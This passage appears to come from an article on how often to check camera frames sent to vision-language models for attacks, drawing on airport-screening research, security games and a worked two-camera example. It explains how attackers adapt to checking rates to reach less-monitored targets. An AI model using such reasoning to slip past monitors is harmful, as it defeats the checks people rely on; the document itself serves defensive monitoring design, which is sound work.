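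Press also extends the rule to checks that can miss the target. If a check recognizes the target only with probability sᵢ, checks should be proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ). For example, if two cameras are equally risky but a check is a quarter as likely to recognize an attack in the first camera's footage, the first camera should get twice as many checks. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) set out the model's assumptions more carefully in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*. They point out that people who pass a checkpoint more often should face a lower chance of a check each time. Likewise, if two cameras are equally risky but one sends ten times as many frames, each of its frames should be a tenth as likely to be checked.

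Individual images don't fit this model well. Software can record which frames it has checked, and a frame doesn't normally come back, so the wasteful repeat checks that the square-root rule avoids would rarely happen anyway. The model also assumes exactly one target, but a stream may contain no attacks or hundreds. The rule is better suited to finding a camera that someone has broken into, because the same cameras keep sending frames and one clean frame doesn't prove that the next will be clean.

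Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, argues that screening should minimize the chance that a terrorist escapes a check, rather than the time taken to find one, because a terrorist who gets through once can attack. In Meng's example, an airport can check 220 of 880 people, whose risks range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6,400. The table gives the chance of escape. Meng calculated the figures for fixed risks, and those for an attacker who chooses a risk level follow from the same checking rates.

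| Rule | Risks stay fixed | Attackers send whoever is least likely to face a check |
|---|---|---|
| Equal checks | 75% | 75% |
| Square root of risk | 33.75% | 87.5% |
| Highest risk first | 15% | 100% |

The order reverses when attackers adapt. Meng mentions that terrorists may game any rule that treats people unequally. Equal checks are best in that example because every terrorist who evades the checks is equally dangerous. But an attack is more likely to succeed on some images than on others, so the operator should check the vulnerable images more often, at rates that leave the attacker nothing to gain by switching to other images.

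### Screening games

Airport security researchers calculate such rates by treating screening as a game in which the defender commits to random checks, and the attacker observes the checking rates and picks the best target. The calculation for the two groups of images solves a very small game of this kind. Los Angeles International Airport has used ARMOR, a system based on such games, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014).

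Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, worked with the US Transportation Security Administration to develop a version for passenger screening. The attacker chooses a time, a category of passenger to pose as and a method, such as a non-metallic explosive. The screener divides the passengers in each category among combinations of machines, which differ in capacity and in what they can detect. An algorithm looks for the division that minimizes the worst expected loss. In simulations with randomly generated losses, setting checks by both risk level and flight worked better than using risk level alone or treating everyone the same.

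The model accounts for things an attacker can't choose, such as the risk level the agency has assigned. This would suit a road network, where someone who has broken into one camera can choose when to attack but can't switch to another camera. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes attackers who arrive when screening is busiest. If a control room can review 200 flagged frames an hour and a storm produces 2,000 an hour, each flagged frame has only a 10% chance of being reviewed.

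Large screening games are hard to solve. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) notes that the 2016 method could handle 110 flights an hour, while 220 can leave Atlanta's airport in that time, and presents a faster method. A road operator could keep the problem small by grouping frames by camera, time of day and weather. No published study seems to have tested these games on images sent to VLMs, and the results would depend on vulnerability estimates, which are still unreliable.

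Games of this kind also make it harder to judge whether checks are in the right place. Holt, Kydd and colleagues (2014), in *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling*, studied a game in which some types of attacker are more likely than others to succeed if nobody searches them. In theory, defenders should search the most reliable types most often, even though attackers should mostly send less reliable ones. Laboratory participants playing for money broadly followed this pattern, although defenders searched the reliable types even more than the theory predicts.

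Suppose an unnoticed attack succeeds 90% of the time on camera A and 60% on camera B, and the operator can watch only one at a time. The operator's best policy is to watch A 60% of the time, which gives the attacker a 36% chance of success on either camera. In Holt and colleagues' model, the attacker's best response is to choose B 60% of the time. The operator will then find attacks more often when watching B, but watching B more would make A the better target.
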